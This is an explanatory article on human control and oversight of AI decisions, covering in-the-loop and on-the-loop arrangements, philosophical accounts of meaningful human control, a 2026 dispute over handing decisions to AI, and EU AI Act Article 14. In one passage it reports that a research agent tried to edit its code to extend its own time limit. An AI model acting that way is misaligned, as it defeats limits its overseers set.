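# Human control over AI decisions: what meaningful oversight requires and how people rank it against safety

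## Human control, human oversight, and the in-the-loop and on-the-loop arrangements

Human control over AI decisions is the ability of people to direct, change or stop what an automated system decides or does. How much control people should keep is a question wherever software makes choices that affect someone, including in hospitals, welfare offices, cars and armies. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to approve or reject applications for personal loans. The system uses each applicant's income, debts and repayment record to estimate how likely they are to repay, and approves everyone who scores above a cutoff the bank has chosen. People can control this process at several points. A loan officer may have to sign each decision, a manager may be free to move the cutoff, and a regulator may have the power to make the bank switch the system off.

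### Control, oversight, autonomy and safety

Human oversight is a form of human control in which people watch an automated system and correct it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a deliberate activity meant to reduce risk, in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, a set standard or the law calls for it. An overseer therefore needs to understand enough to notice a problem and have the power to act on it.

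Human autonomy is people's freedom to make choices about their own lives. At the bank, it belongs mainly to the applicants and depends on whether they can shop around, find out why the bank refused them, or ask for a person to handle the case. Machine autonomy is a separate concept, which Human Rights Watch (2012), in its case against "killer robots", defined as a machine's ability to operate without human supervision.

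Surveys usually describe safety as a system working reliably and not harming people. A safe lending system, for example, rarely refuses people who would have repaid or lends to people whom the debt will ruin.

Control, oversight, autonomy and safety can each exist at a bank without the others. A bank has only control if its head of lending can move the cutoff or switch the system off at any moment, but nobody looks at the system's decisions, it refuses many sound applicants, and they have no other lender. At another bank, a clerk reads every decision and marks the mistakes, but the software doesn't let the clerk change them and management files the notes unread. The clerk is doing the work of oversight without control, though under Gaube and colleagues' definition this is oversight in name only. Elsewhere, applicants can compare lenders, turn down an offer or go to a branch where people decide.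 They keep their autonomy even if the bank uses a sealed, error-prone system that it doesn't check and can't alter. A sealed system could also happen to be accurate and fair, which would make it safe even if no one watched it, no one could change it and applicants had no choice.

More human control does not always bring more safety. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, warn against overrating human control because giving a machine more independence can make it safer. Drunk driving, for example, is not a problem for a self-driving car. A loan officer with full power to override a lending system can use that power to reject applicants because of the neighborhood they live in. Control improves safety most when a system is worse than its owners believed, or gets worse as the economy moves away from the conditions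 in its training data, because a bank without control then has no way to fix the problem.

Not all specialists use the terms this way. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for measures that act before or during operation to prevent failures, and use "oversight" mostly for work that finds and repairs failures afterwards or sets policy. By these definitions, a loan officer who must sign each loan exercises control, while an auditor who reads last month's files provides oversight. They concede that the distinction depends on what one counts as the system. An inspector at the end of an automated production line is an overseer if the system is only the production line, but part of the controls if the system includes the inspector.

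Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control without reference to the machine, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a bank whose software obeys every instruction has still lost control if it can no longer tell good borrowers from bad ones. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) compared online communities that discuss AI agents and found that they often used the phrase "human control" but did not share a meaning for it. People concerned with deploying agents used it to mean limits on what the software may do, while more social communities used it to mean legitimacy, identity and accountability. People asked to rate or rank "human control" in a survey may therefore be judging different things.

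### Who acts first, and what happens if nobody acts

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. For example, when a system scores a loan application and recommends rejection, a loan officer opens the file and confirms or changes the recommendation before the bank writes to the applicant. If the officer does nothing, the applicant waits. An officer who recognises a mistake can stop a wrongful rejection or approval before it does any harm. However, the arrangement cannot prevent harm caused by the wait, and it lets the officer turn a correct recommendation into a wrong decision.

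In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. For example, the bank could hold each loan decision for an hour before sending it, while an officer watches the decisions come in and can pull any of them back. If the officer does nothing, the letter goes out, so the only errors stopped are those somebody notices within the hour. The bank can reopen a wrongful rejection later, although the applicant may have lost a flat or a car in the meantime. Money already lent to someone who cannot repay is harder to get back.

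In fully automatic operation, nobody monitors the decisions as they happen. The system decides, the bank's computers send the letter or the money, and no person can stop an individual error before it takes effect. Fixed limits, such as a rule that the software never lends above a certain sum, can still stop some errors, and complaints or audits may lead the bank to correct others later.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the person in the loop as a gate that every decision must pass through, and the person on the loop as a switch that can stop a process that otherwise runs by default. They point out that an influential scale of levels of automation hides this difference. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves; at level 6, the person has a limited time to veto it. The scale treats this as one more small step towards automation,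 but it reverses the effect of doing nothing. A loan officer who is ill, distracted or swamped blocks every loan under an approval rule and lets them all through under a veto rule.

The same bank can use several arrangements at once. It might let the system approve loans automatically and send every proposed rejection to an officer. It could then truthfully advertise a human in the loop, even though no one would check for wrongful approvals. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. Readers therefore learn little from the phrase "human in the loop" unless they know which decisions it covers. Yet *Humanwashing* (2026) describes it as developers' most common assurance that people oversee AI decisions.

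AI agents are programs that turn a user's goal into a plan and carry it out through other software. They give ordinary computer users the choice between approving an AI's actions beforehand and stopping it while it runs. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that the agent asks permission before consequential actions and that they can stop it at any time. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to examine what such promises require. They argue that a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Yet a user who has to review every action gets little practical value from the agent.

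A formal place in the process does not guarantee any influence over it. Human Rights Watch classed some weapons with a human supervisor as "fully autonomous" because the supervision was so limited. It cited robotic warfare specialist Peter W. Singer's account of an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. According to Singer, operators had half a second to veto the system's decisions and seldom chose to try. Baum and Laux argue that someone who must click "approve" on every case but exercises no judgment is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. They conclude that a trained person who monitors the system and can intervene may protect people better than someone who approves each case perfunctorily.

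### How much time a reviewer has

If one loan officer must approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day with no breaks, each decision gets 28.8 seconds. With 10,000 decisions, each gets 2.9 seconds. In half a minute, an officer could perhaps notice that an income is missing a zero, but could not read a year of bank statements. In 2.9 seconds, an officer can do little more than read a name and click. To spend five minutes on every file, the bank would need 11 officers for 1,000 applications a day and 105 for 10,000, which might defeat the purpose of buying the system.

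How long a reviewer needs depends on the task. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives the example of a reviewer who can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving but needs longer to judge whether the driver is committing an offence. Judging most doubtful loans is more like the second task. Time pressure also increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls in-the-loop control the strongest but slowest arrangement, and describes it as turning into rubber-stamping as volume rises. An officer on the loop who tries to follow all 10,000 decisions still has only 2.9 seconds for each, and errors now go through whenever the officer's attention lapses.

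The bank might prefer to have an officer check a random sample of 500 files, which allows almost a minute for each. If the system gets 2% of its 10,000 decisions wrong, it makes 200 errors, and the sample will contain about 10 of them. By chance, that number would usually vary between about 4 and 16. Even if the officer recognises every error in the sample, about 190 errors will remain in force.

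The random check is therefore a poor way to rescue individual applicants, but it works better for monitoring the error rate. Ten errors in 500 files suggest a rate of about 2%, and if the next sample contained 25, the bank would have good reason to think that something had changed.

Choosing files more carefully can help the officer find more errors. If the system flagged the 500 cases it was least certain about, and half of all errors were among them, the officer would see 100 errors instead of 10. This depends on the errors being concentrated in the uncertain cases, because the officer would never see errors the system made with confidence. The EDPS warns that automated systems often assess their own limits poorly and may not hand over a case even when they register high uncertainty.

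### One decision or the whole system

A loan officer who corrects ten of a system's decisions has not fixed the cause of the errors. Suppose the system marks down everyone who has changed jobs recently, and so rejects nurses on short contracts who always repay. The officer can approve each nurse whose file comes up, but the system will make the same mistake in the next batch. Someone with authority over the design has to change how the system treats job changes.

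Gaube and colleagues separate these powers into layers. In the real-time layer, people halt, change or override single outputs. In the systemic layer, they look at patterns across many cases and recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system, or reorganise the work around it. In the compliance layer, they enforce legal and contractual duties. At the bank, these people would be the loan officer, the team that maintains the model, and a compliance officer who can require the team to retrain it. None of them can easily do the others' work. The loan officer sees one applicant at a time and may never notice the pattern with the nurses. The modelling team can find that pattern but doesn't know that a particular nurse needs the money by Friday.

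Timing matters as well as rank. Reviewing a decision afterwards can improve future decisions, but it can't change the one under review unless the bank can undo it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which tutors read records of students' conversations with an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers after the students have received them. According to the study, such delayed review is likely to spread because it can handle far more cases than live supervision.

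People can also control a system in advance by setting limits on what it may do. Baum and Laux think this may still work for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to follow. It depends on the limits holding, and sometimes they fail. Passi and Singh describe a test of the AI Scientist, a research agent that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran past the time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

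The decisions whether to deploy a system and when to shut it down sit above these arrangements. Shutdown is a blunt form of control because it ends the system's right decisions along with its wrong ones. The power to use it is of little use to a bank that has dismissed the staff who could process applications by hand. The people with this power are often far from the daily work. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, says that the driver of an automated car can share control with vehicle designers, regulators and society at large, who exercise it from a distance. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. For example, a loan officer may have the last word on every file at a bank whose directors cannot say what raises an applicant's score. If an outside supplier can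 replace the model overnight, the bank's control over its lending depends on its contract with that supplier.

### How "meaningful human control" entered the debate

The argument over what counts as real control took its present form in the debate on autonomous weapons. In a 2012 report, Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons into those with a human in, on or out of the loop, and quoted a US Air Force prediction that people would increasingly be on the loop rather than in it. In spring 2013, a British minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The defence ministry's doctrine was less definite. According to a 2011 note, letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and would be legal if the system properly applied the laws of war.

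A promise of "human control" rules out almost nothing unless control is defined, because somebody always sets the terms of a weapon's mission. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British non-governmental organisation Article 36, addressed this gap by calling for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks. It named some minimum requirements: the operator must have adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects; a person must take a positive action to start the attack; and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Article 36 added that control stops being meaningful when one weapon makes a series of attacks that each need fresh consideration. A similar problem arises when a bank officer approves 400 loans with a single click.

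In November 2013, the group Article 36, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*, asked governments meeting in Geneva to settle at what point control over a weapon ceases to be meaningful. Many took up the phrase "meaningful human control". According to Abbink and colleagues, it succeeded because it left room for some machine autonomy, non-specialists could understand it, and diplomats could use it without reopening the old quarrel over how to define "autonomy". Its looseness also caused confusion. UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, observed that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", which made it unclear whether they wanted control over each attack, over a weapon's critical functions or over the weapon as a whole.

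The phrase then spread to civilian technology. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed it into a general theory that also covers self-driving cars. The theory requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its results trace back to a person who can answer for them. Researchers have since applied the idea to robotic surgery, recruitment software and medical decision support. *Humanwashing* finds that the problems critics raised about weapons also occur in finance.

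Official principles for civilian AI tend to list human control and safety as separate items. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI contain seven requirements, including "human agency and oversight" and "technical robustness and safety". Organizations can publish such a list without saying which requirement matters more.

Large majorities of the public say human control over AI matters when pollsters ask about it by itself. But in several studies that make people choose, though not all, people rank human control below safety.

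## Philosophical accounts of what makes human control meaningful

Article 36 listed what an operator needs before an attack, but it did not explain why those things make control meaningful, or how to check for them in a car or a lending system. Philosophers have mostly approached the problem through responsibility. Suppose the bank's software refuses a loan to a nurse who would have repaid it, and she loses a flat. The loan officer followed the score, the modelling team built the system in good faith, and the directors bought what every other bank was buying. If nobody can fairly blame any of them, there is a responsibility gap.

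*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) traces this worry to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that people deserve blame only for what they could to some extent predict and control. Software that learns from data is harder to predict and control. The paper distinguishes four kinds of gap. A gap in culpability leaves nobody to blame. A gap in moral accountability means that nobody involved can explain to the nurse what happened. If the lender were a state agency, there could also be a gap in public accountability, with officials unable to explain their own system to a parliament. A gap in active responsibility arises before any harm occurs, when the people with a duty to prevent it cannot do so.

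Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist, or that AI creates new ones. Veluwenkamp (2022) replies that control would matter even if they were right, because someone would then be responsible for every harm, and that should be someone who had real control.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their 2018 account on a theory of ordinary human action that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, which means they think people can be responsible for what they do even if genes, upbringing and brain chemistry fully explain it. For a compatibilist, responsibility depends on how the process behind an action works, which makes the theory easier to extend to machines. If responsibility depended instead on a special human power to escape causes, handing any decision to a machine might destroy that responsibility.

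In Fischer and Ravizza's sense, a person has guidance control over an action if the process that produces it meets two conditions. First, the process must respond to reasons. In a wide enough range of situations, it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and lead the person to do so. Someone with agoraphobia may fail this condition if they see a stranger collapse in the street and know that they ought to help, but are unable to leave the house. Second, the process must be the person's own, which requires them to see that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for what they do. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin owns the result because they chose to rely on chance. A victim of brainwashing does not own their actions, however sensibly they respond to reasons.

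Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also counted machines as part of the process. When the bank lends money, the process includes the model, the cutoff, the officers and the forms they fill in. This whole arrangement must respond to reasons, a condition they call tracking. Ownership becomes a second condition, which they call tracing. They regard both as necessary for meaningful human control.

### Tracking

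A system meets the tracking condition if it is "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, a tennis fan might see Federer win Wimbledon on television, unaware that rain has stopped play and the channel is showing last year's final. If Federer later wins the real match, the fan's belief that he won is true and well supported, but it isn't knowledge, because the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

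The same test works for the bank. Let P stand for "this applicant can repay". The lending system tracks P if two things hold:

- If P were true, the system would classify the applicant as able to repay.
- If P were false, it would not.

These claims concern what would happen in a range of possible cases, so a good record is not enough to establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but researchers found that it relied on the snow in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A lending model could make a similar mistake if most of the bad loans in its training data came through one careless broker. It might learn to rate that broker's clients as worse risks and do well in every test on old data, then reject a sound borrower who happened to use that broker. A probabilistic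 system can still meet the tracking condition without being perfect, and how reliable it must be depends on its purpose.

To meet the condition, the system must track both the facts and people's reasons for acting on them. Suppose the bank decides that it is unfair to treat parental leave as a break in employment. If the software keeps penalising parents because nobody can find where it learned to do so, it no longer tracks the bank's reasons, even if it forecasts repayment extremely well.

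A system can pass this test and still serve bad ends. For example, a predatory lender might use software that reliably finds the borrowers it wants, who will struggle for years and keep paying penalty fees. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence. They describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is guilty of a deliberate crime. This kind of control makes it possible to hold someone responsible, but it does not ensure a good outcome.

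Engineers can improve tracking by making the machine more sensitive to the relevant reasons or by simplifying its surroundings. A car that copes badly with cyclists may still track those reasons if it drives only in lanes that cyclists cannot enter. The bank could likewise restrict its software to salaried applicants with a long credit history and send everyone else to an officer.

### Tracing

A person can be responsible for an act because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink while knowing that they would be driving home. If somebody secretly drugged the driver's tea, that person is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases that involve several people and a machine. Their tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand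 its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

It matters that the same person understands both the system's weaknesses and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that commanders will make up for them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. At the bank, the modelling team might know that the software is unreliable for self-employed people but assume that the officers will check those files. The officers might know that they are responsible for every decision they sign but assume that the team has tested the software on everyone. No one then has both the necessary knowledge and the necessary sense of duty, which leaves a responsibility gap for decisions about self-employed applicants.

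People who rely on a system also have a duty to check it before using it. A pilot who cannot override a faulty collision-avoidance system in mid-air may be responsible for failing to inspect it on the ground. The pilot depends on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and if one of them was careless, the responsibility may lie with that person. Designers therefore owe users a system they can realistically inspect. A supplier that will not tell the bank which kinds of applicant its training data covered makes the tracing condition harder to satisfy. The condition is meant to prevent harm as well as allocate blame, since someone who knows a system's weaknesses and expects to answer for them has a motive to act early.

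### How a person who presses a button can fail both conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the example of an operator whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". At the bank, this would be an officer who clicks "approve" whenever the screen turns green. If the applicant's stated income were ten times too high, the screen would still turn green and the officer would click, so the click adds nothing to tracking. It also adds nothing to tracing if the officer doesn't know when the software fails and thinks of the decisions as the machine's.

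The bank could repair both failures without changing the officer's job. The conditions apply to the whole arrangement, so a modelling team elsewhere in the bank could satisfy them by understanding the software, keeping it within its limits and accepting responsibility for it. The control would then belong to the team, so it would be unfair to blame the officer for a bad loan and misleading to advertise the officer's approval as the safeguard.

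### Whose reasons, and which kind

The tracking condition refers to "relevant" human reasons but does not specify whose, and they may be an operator's, a designer's or a legislature's. For cars, Santoni de Sio and colleagues address this by ordering reasons on a scale of proximity. A driver's intention to turn right is proximal because it is simple and close in time to the car's movement. The plan to get home is more distal, as is the wish to sleep well and do a good job the next day. Traffic law, which expresses the reasons of a whole society, is more distal still.

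The scale is most useful for dual-mode cars, which either a person or the software can drive. In 2016 a driver died when a car in automated mode failed to distinguish a large white truck from the sky. These cars respond well to proximal intentions, because the driver can take over by touching the wheel or the pedals. But a driver who lets the software steer also wants to arrive safely. A car that detected that the driver was inattentive and stopped gently would respond better to that more distal reason. The extra automation would increase human control in the tracking sense, although the driver would have less to do.

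The scale orders reasons by distance, but people still have to decide which should prevail when they conflict. For example, a loan officer may want to approve a friend's loan against the bank's lending policy, which may itself break a law against discrimination. Software that always follows the more distal reason protects the public but reduces the officer's discretion.

Veluwenkamp found a different ambiguity, in the word "reason" itself. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If a loan officer refuses an applicant because of a false rumour that her employer is closing, the officer has a motivating reason to refuse, but the normative reasons favour approval. Engineers need to know which kind of reason a system should respond to.

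Veluwenkamp noticed that researchers who tried to apply the theory tended to write about intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. He argues that the theory's origins show this to be a mistake. A drug addict responds to motivating reasons, namely a craving and the belief that the drug will satisfy it. If that were enough for control, addiction would not threaten it. The addict has lost the ability to act on normative reasons, the facts that favour stopping, so tracking must concern reasons of this kind.

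This correction creates a problem for assigning responsibility. Many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that reasons are agent-neutral. If approving a loan would produce more happiness, that is a reason for the officer, the modelling team and the regulator alike. It then makes no sense to ask whose reasons the software tracked, so tracking cannot identify who is responsible when something goes wrong. Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders of the theory could reject agent-neutral reasons, but they would then disagree with many moral philosophers. They could return to motivating reasons, but they would lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Or they could let tracing alone determine who is responsible, which he thinks is the most plausible option.

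His preferred solution has a drawback. If tracking means responding to the facts that count, a machine could satisfy it just by getting the answer right, without any human influence. Only tracing would then ensure that the control is human. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) raises a related problem about choices that reasons do not settle. If the bank has money for one more loan and two applicants have equally good but quite different claims to it, the software has no right answer to track.

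### Turning the conditions into a design

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) proposed four properties to give engineers something more definite to work with. They illustrated the properties with self-driving cars and with software that scores video job interviews. The hiring example also applies easily to loans.

The system should have an explicit domain of use, with moral as well as technical boundaries. The bank would have to write down which applicants the software can assess reliably and which uses are unacceptable, such as inferring an illness from card payments. The software should also represent the task in a way that is compatible with how people understand it. Loan officers may think a good borrower is someone who can afford the loan, while the model has learned to predict who will not default within twelve months.

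Another property is that people should not have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off the software's recommendations. The manager has formal authority but has lost the ability to use it. Giving such a manager more formal authority would make the imbalance worse.

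Finally, the system should link its actions to human decisions in both directions. Whoever sets the cutoff should know at the time that they are making a moral choice, and anyone who later investigates a wrongful refusal should be able to find out who set the cutoff and why. This goes further than the original tracing condition because it requires records. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard the four properties as necessary but not sufficient, so an engineer can use them to show that a system lacks meaningful human control but not to certify that it has it. They also leave open how much of each property is enough.

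### Starting from the overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start instead with the person overseeing the system. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and identify four conditions a person needs in order to do that.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. A disconnected stop button or a comment box that nobody reads does not provide it. A button that would halt a whole production line does, even if pressing it is an unattractive option. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, how one could intervene and what the intervention would do. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow through with it. People can lack it because they are exhausted, or because the job is too dull for any normal person to stay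 focused. Someone with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. An overseer of university admissions who deliberately marks down applicants of colour is not effective, despite having plenty of power and knowledge.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. They sum up their view in a formula:

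*Effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions*

A person can meet one part without the other. A loan officer who turns down applicants out of prejudice is fully responsible for the result but is worse than useless as a safeguard. The test of fitting intentions is where this approach differs most from tracking and tracing. The predatory lender's software can satisfy both of those conditions, but the lender's staff would fail the test because they are not trying to protect the people at risk.

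The approach also shows how well-meant rules can backfire. Making officers accountable for overriding the software may keep them alert, but if they have to file a report for every override, they may let doubtful decisions stand. An officer who must both protect applicants and meet a sales target has a conflict of roles that training cannot remove. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies this point to job design, proposing that people are more likely to keep the right intentions if they find the work meaningful and have a chance to master it.

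Some evidence suggests that people feel the difference between real and empty control. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. This result concerns how responsible people feel, which may differ from how responsible they are. Still, a bank that gives its officers no meaningful choice should not expect them to act as if they were in charge.

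The four conditions describe an individual overseer, but sometimes someone else is responsible for a failure. If an officer with 1,000 files a day misses an error, Sterz and colleagues' test correctly shows that the officer lacked epistemic access. Tracing extends responsibility to the manager who set the workload, provided that the manager understood how it would affect the checks.

### Control when nobody is acting

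If tracking depends on how a system would respond, a system can satisfy it even when no one is monitoring it. Some critics of autonomous weapons think this is a serious mistake. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell have argued that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. The best reason for their view is that circumstances change after people have started a machine, and someone present can notice things that nobody foresaw.

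Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that control does not require closeness in time or space. Commanders can control a weapon by choosing where and when to use it, and they are to blame if they choose badly. But they have this control only if they understand the weapon, and the two philosophers doubt that existing military procedures guarantee that understanding. A commander would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, the likely presence of civilians, the chance of the enemy tampering with the software, and whether staff could deactivate the weapon in time.

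Wood (2026) takes the case for control in advance further. He describes an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from heavy farm machinery. People can use it responsibly by keeping it away from farmland, or by launching it at night when farmers are indoors. Artillery is generally considered to be under human control even though the gunner cannot call back a shell. Wood argues that a machine that works within such limits extends the will of the people who launched it. His argument assumes that they act in good faith and that the software does not keep learning after launch.

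Wood also thinks the tracking condition is too demanding. Suppose he sets his office thermostat and forgets that he is expecting a colleague with a medical condition, who will find the room too cold. The thermostat doesn't respond to the moral reason to turn up the heating, yet he plainly controls it, even if he does so thoughtlessly. A defender of tracking could answer that the condition applies to Wood and the thermostat together, and that together they failed to respond to the colleague's needs. The disagreement is then about whether "meaningful" control includes control that somebody exercises badly.

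Control does not always need a person on duty, because people can set limits in advance. On Friday evening, the bank could tell the software to lend only to salaried applicants, never to lend above a certain sum, and to stop if applications suddenly double. Those limits hold all weekend without anyone present. But if a large local employer collapses on Saturday, the software will keep treating its workers as safe borrowers until Monday, unless somebody included a rule for that. How much control remains when nobody is there depends on how well people foresaw what could happen.

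### What control is for

Philosophers who agree on what control is may still disagree about why it matters. Suppose the bank's software comes to wrongly refuse fewer applicants and make fewer ruinous loans than any loan officer.

If control is only a means to safety, its value depends on whether people improve the results. Sterz and colleagues say that oversight should not be an end in itself. Suppose the system from the previous section gets 200 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and officers override 300 decisions. If 100 of those were wrong and 200 were right, the overrides remove 100 errors and add 200, raising the total to 300. If 180 were wrong and 120 were right, the total falls to 140. As long as both kinds of error are equally harmful, overriding helps when more than half of the overrides are right. So officers who would do worse than the software if they decided alone can still improve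 its results if they intervene only when they have relevant information that it lacks.

When people cannot manage even that, safety becomes a reason against giving them control over individual decisions. Abbink and colleagues note that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, may see a duty to replace human operators with machines that protect people better. The power to change or stop the whole system would still offer some protection in case the software got worse. But for a safe enough system, that protection might not justify the burden of maintaining it.

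The argument from responsibility holds up better. Even excellent software will wrong some applicants, and they are entitled to an answer from somebody. Tracing requires someone who understands what the software can do and accepts responsibility for using it. That person need not approve each loan or outperform the software, and a bank can know a model's error rates and weak spots without being able to reproduce its judgments. The requirement is harder to meet if the software is better because it relies on patterns that nobody understands, since people may then be unable to say where it will fail. Philosophers also disagree about whether responsibility gaps are bad in themselves. Someone who thinks they are not will treat responsibility as one more means to safety, and may accept a gap if fewer people come to harm.

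The third view is that people should govern themselves, and that doing so has value whatever the results. Battaglia argues that it is wrong to give machines authority over human life and death, however advanced they are, because a machine's ability to operate by itself is different from the autonomy of a moral agent. This argument is strong because better machine performance doesn't answer it. But people routinely hand over decisions to doctors, pilots and courts without ceasing to govern themselves. Delegation seems compatible with self-government when people choose it, understand roughly what they have given away and can take it back.

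The argument from self-government also depends on whose self-government is at stake. A loan officer's power to veto a machine's decision does little for an applicant's freedom to run her own life, and a fair machine and a choice of lenders may do more. The argument is strongest when the people bound by a decision are the ones entitled to make it, as in lawmaking. Whether the public values control for its own sake or for what it achieves is a separate, empirical question.

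### The dispute of November 2026

These questions became a public dispute in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about giving AI life-critical decisions. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

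Leaders of rival companies took the opposite side. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He distinguished AI that governs people from AI that carries out a task. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of Axios's follow-up, gives driving a car, designing a cancer drug and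 writing software from start to finish as his examples of tasks. He said that more independence for AI would be desirable in many such cases and would save many lives. He also said that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, to protect jobs and to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that Amodei also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed. But Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times pointed out that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

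The case for handing over decisions deserves more serious consideration than it got in the dispute. If a superintelligent system could prevent wars or epidemics that human governments would blunder into, then insisting on human decisions would lead to deaths, and the people who died would have had no say in that either. This follows from the safety argument, and anyone who values control purely as a means has to take it seriously. Wang and Altman's side can answer that results are not all that matters. They can also appeal to safety, because people might be unable to take power back from a superintelligent system if it turned out to be worse than they had believed.

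Amodei's position combines two of the views above. He judges control over tasks largely by its results, but in government he treats self-determination as something that results cannot outweigh. This distinction is reasonable but hard to maintain. One bank's lending software performs a task, but if every bank in a country used the same software, it would help determine who can buy a home or start a business, although nobody had voted to give it that role.

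The tracking condition would not rule out handing control to a superintelligent system, since such a system might respond to human reasons better than any government does. The tracing condition would be much harder to satisfy, because some person would have to understand what the system could do and still be in a position to answer for it.

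## What laws and official rules require of the human overseer

Lawmakers who require human oversight have to write duties that a company can carry out and a court can check. The most detailed civilian rules are in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. They cover "high-risk" systems, including software that scores people for credit or sorts job applicants. The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. If a bank buys its lending software, the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

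### Article 14, duty by duty

The European Commission's amended text of *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. EU law therefore treats human oversight as a means to safety, although surveys often present the two as competing priorities.

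The provider can build oversight measures into the software or specify them for the deployer to put in place. These measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and where it is used. The abilities overseers must have also depend on what is "appropriate and proportionate", so a nuisance like spam may not require the same safeguards as a wrongful loan refusal.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice anomalies. For example, a supplier of lending software might have to tell the bank that the software's training data included few nurses on short contracts. The tracing condition demands similar knowledge, but Article 14 does not require the person who has it to also accept responsibility for the results.

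Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest goal, because an overseer can know about the bias and still give in to it, and the article sets no limit on how often that may happen.

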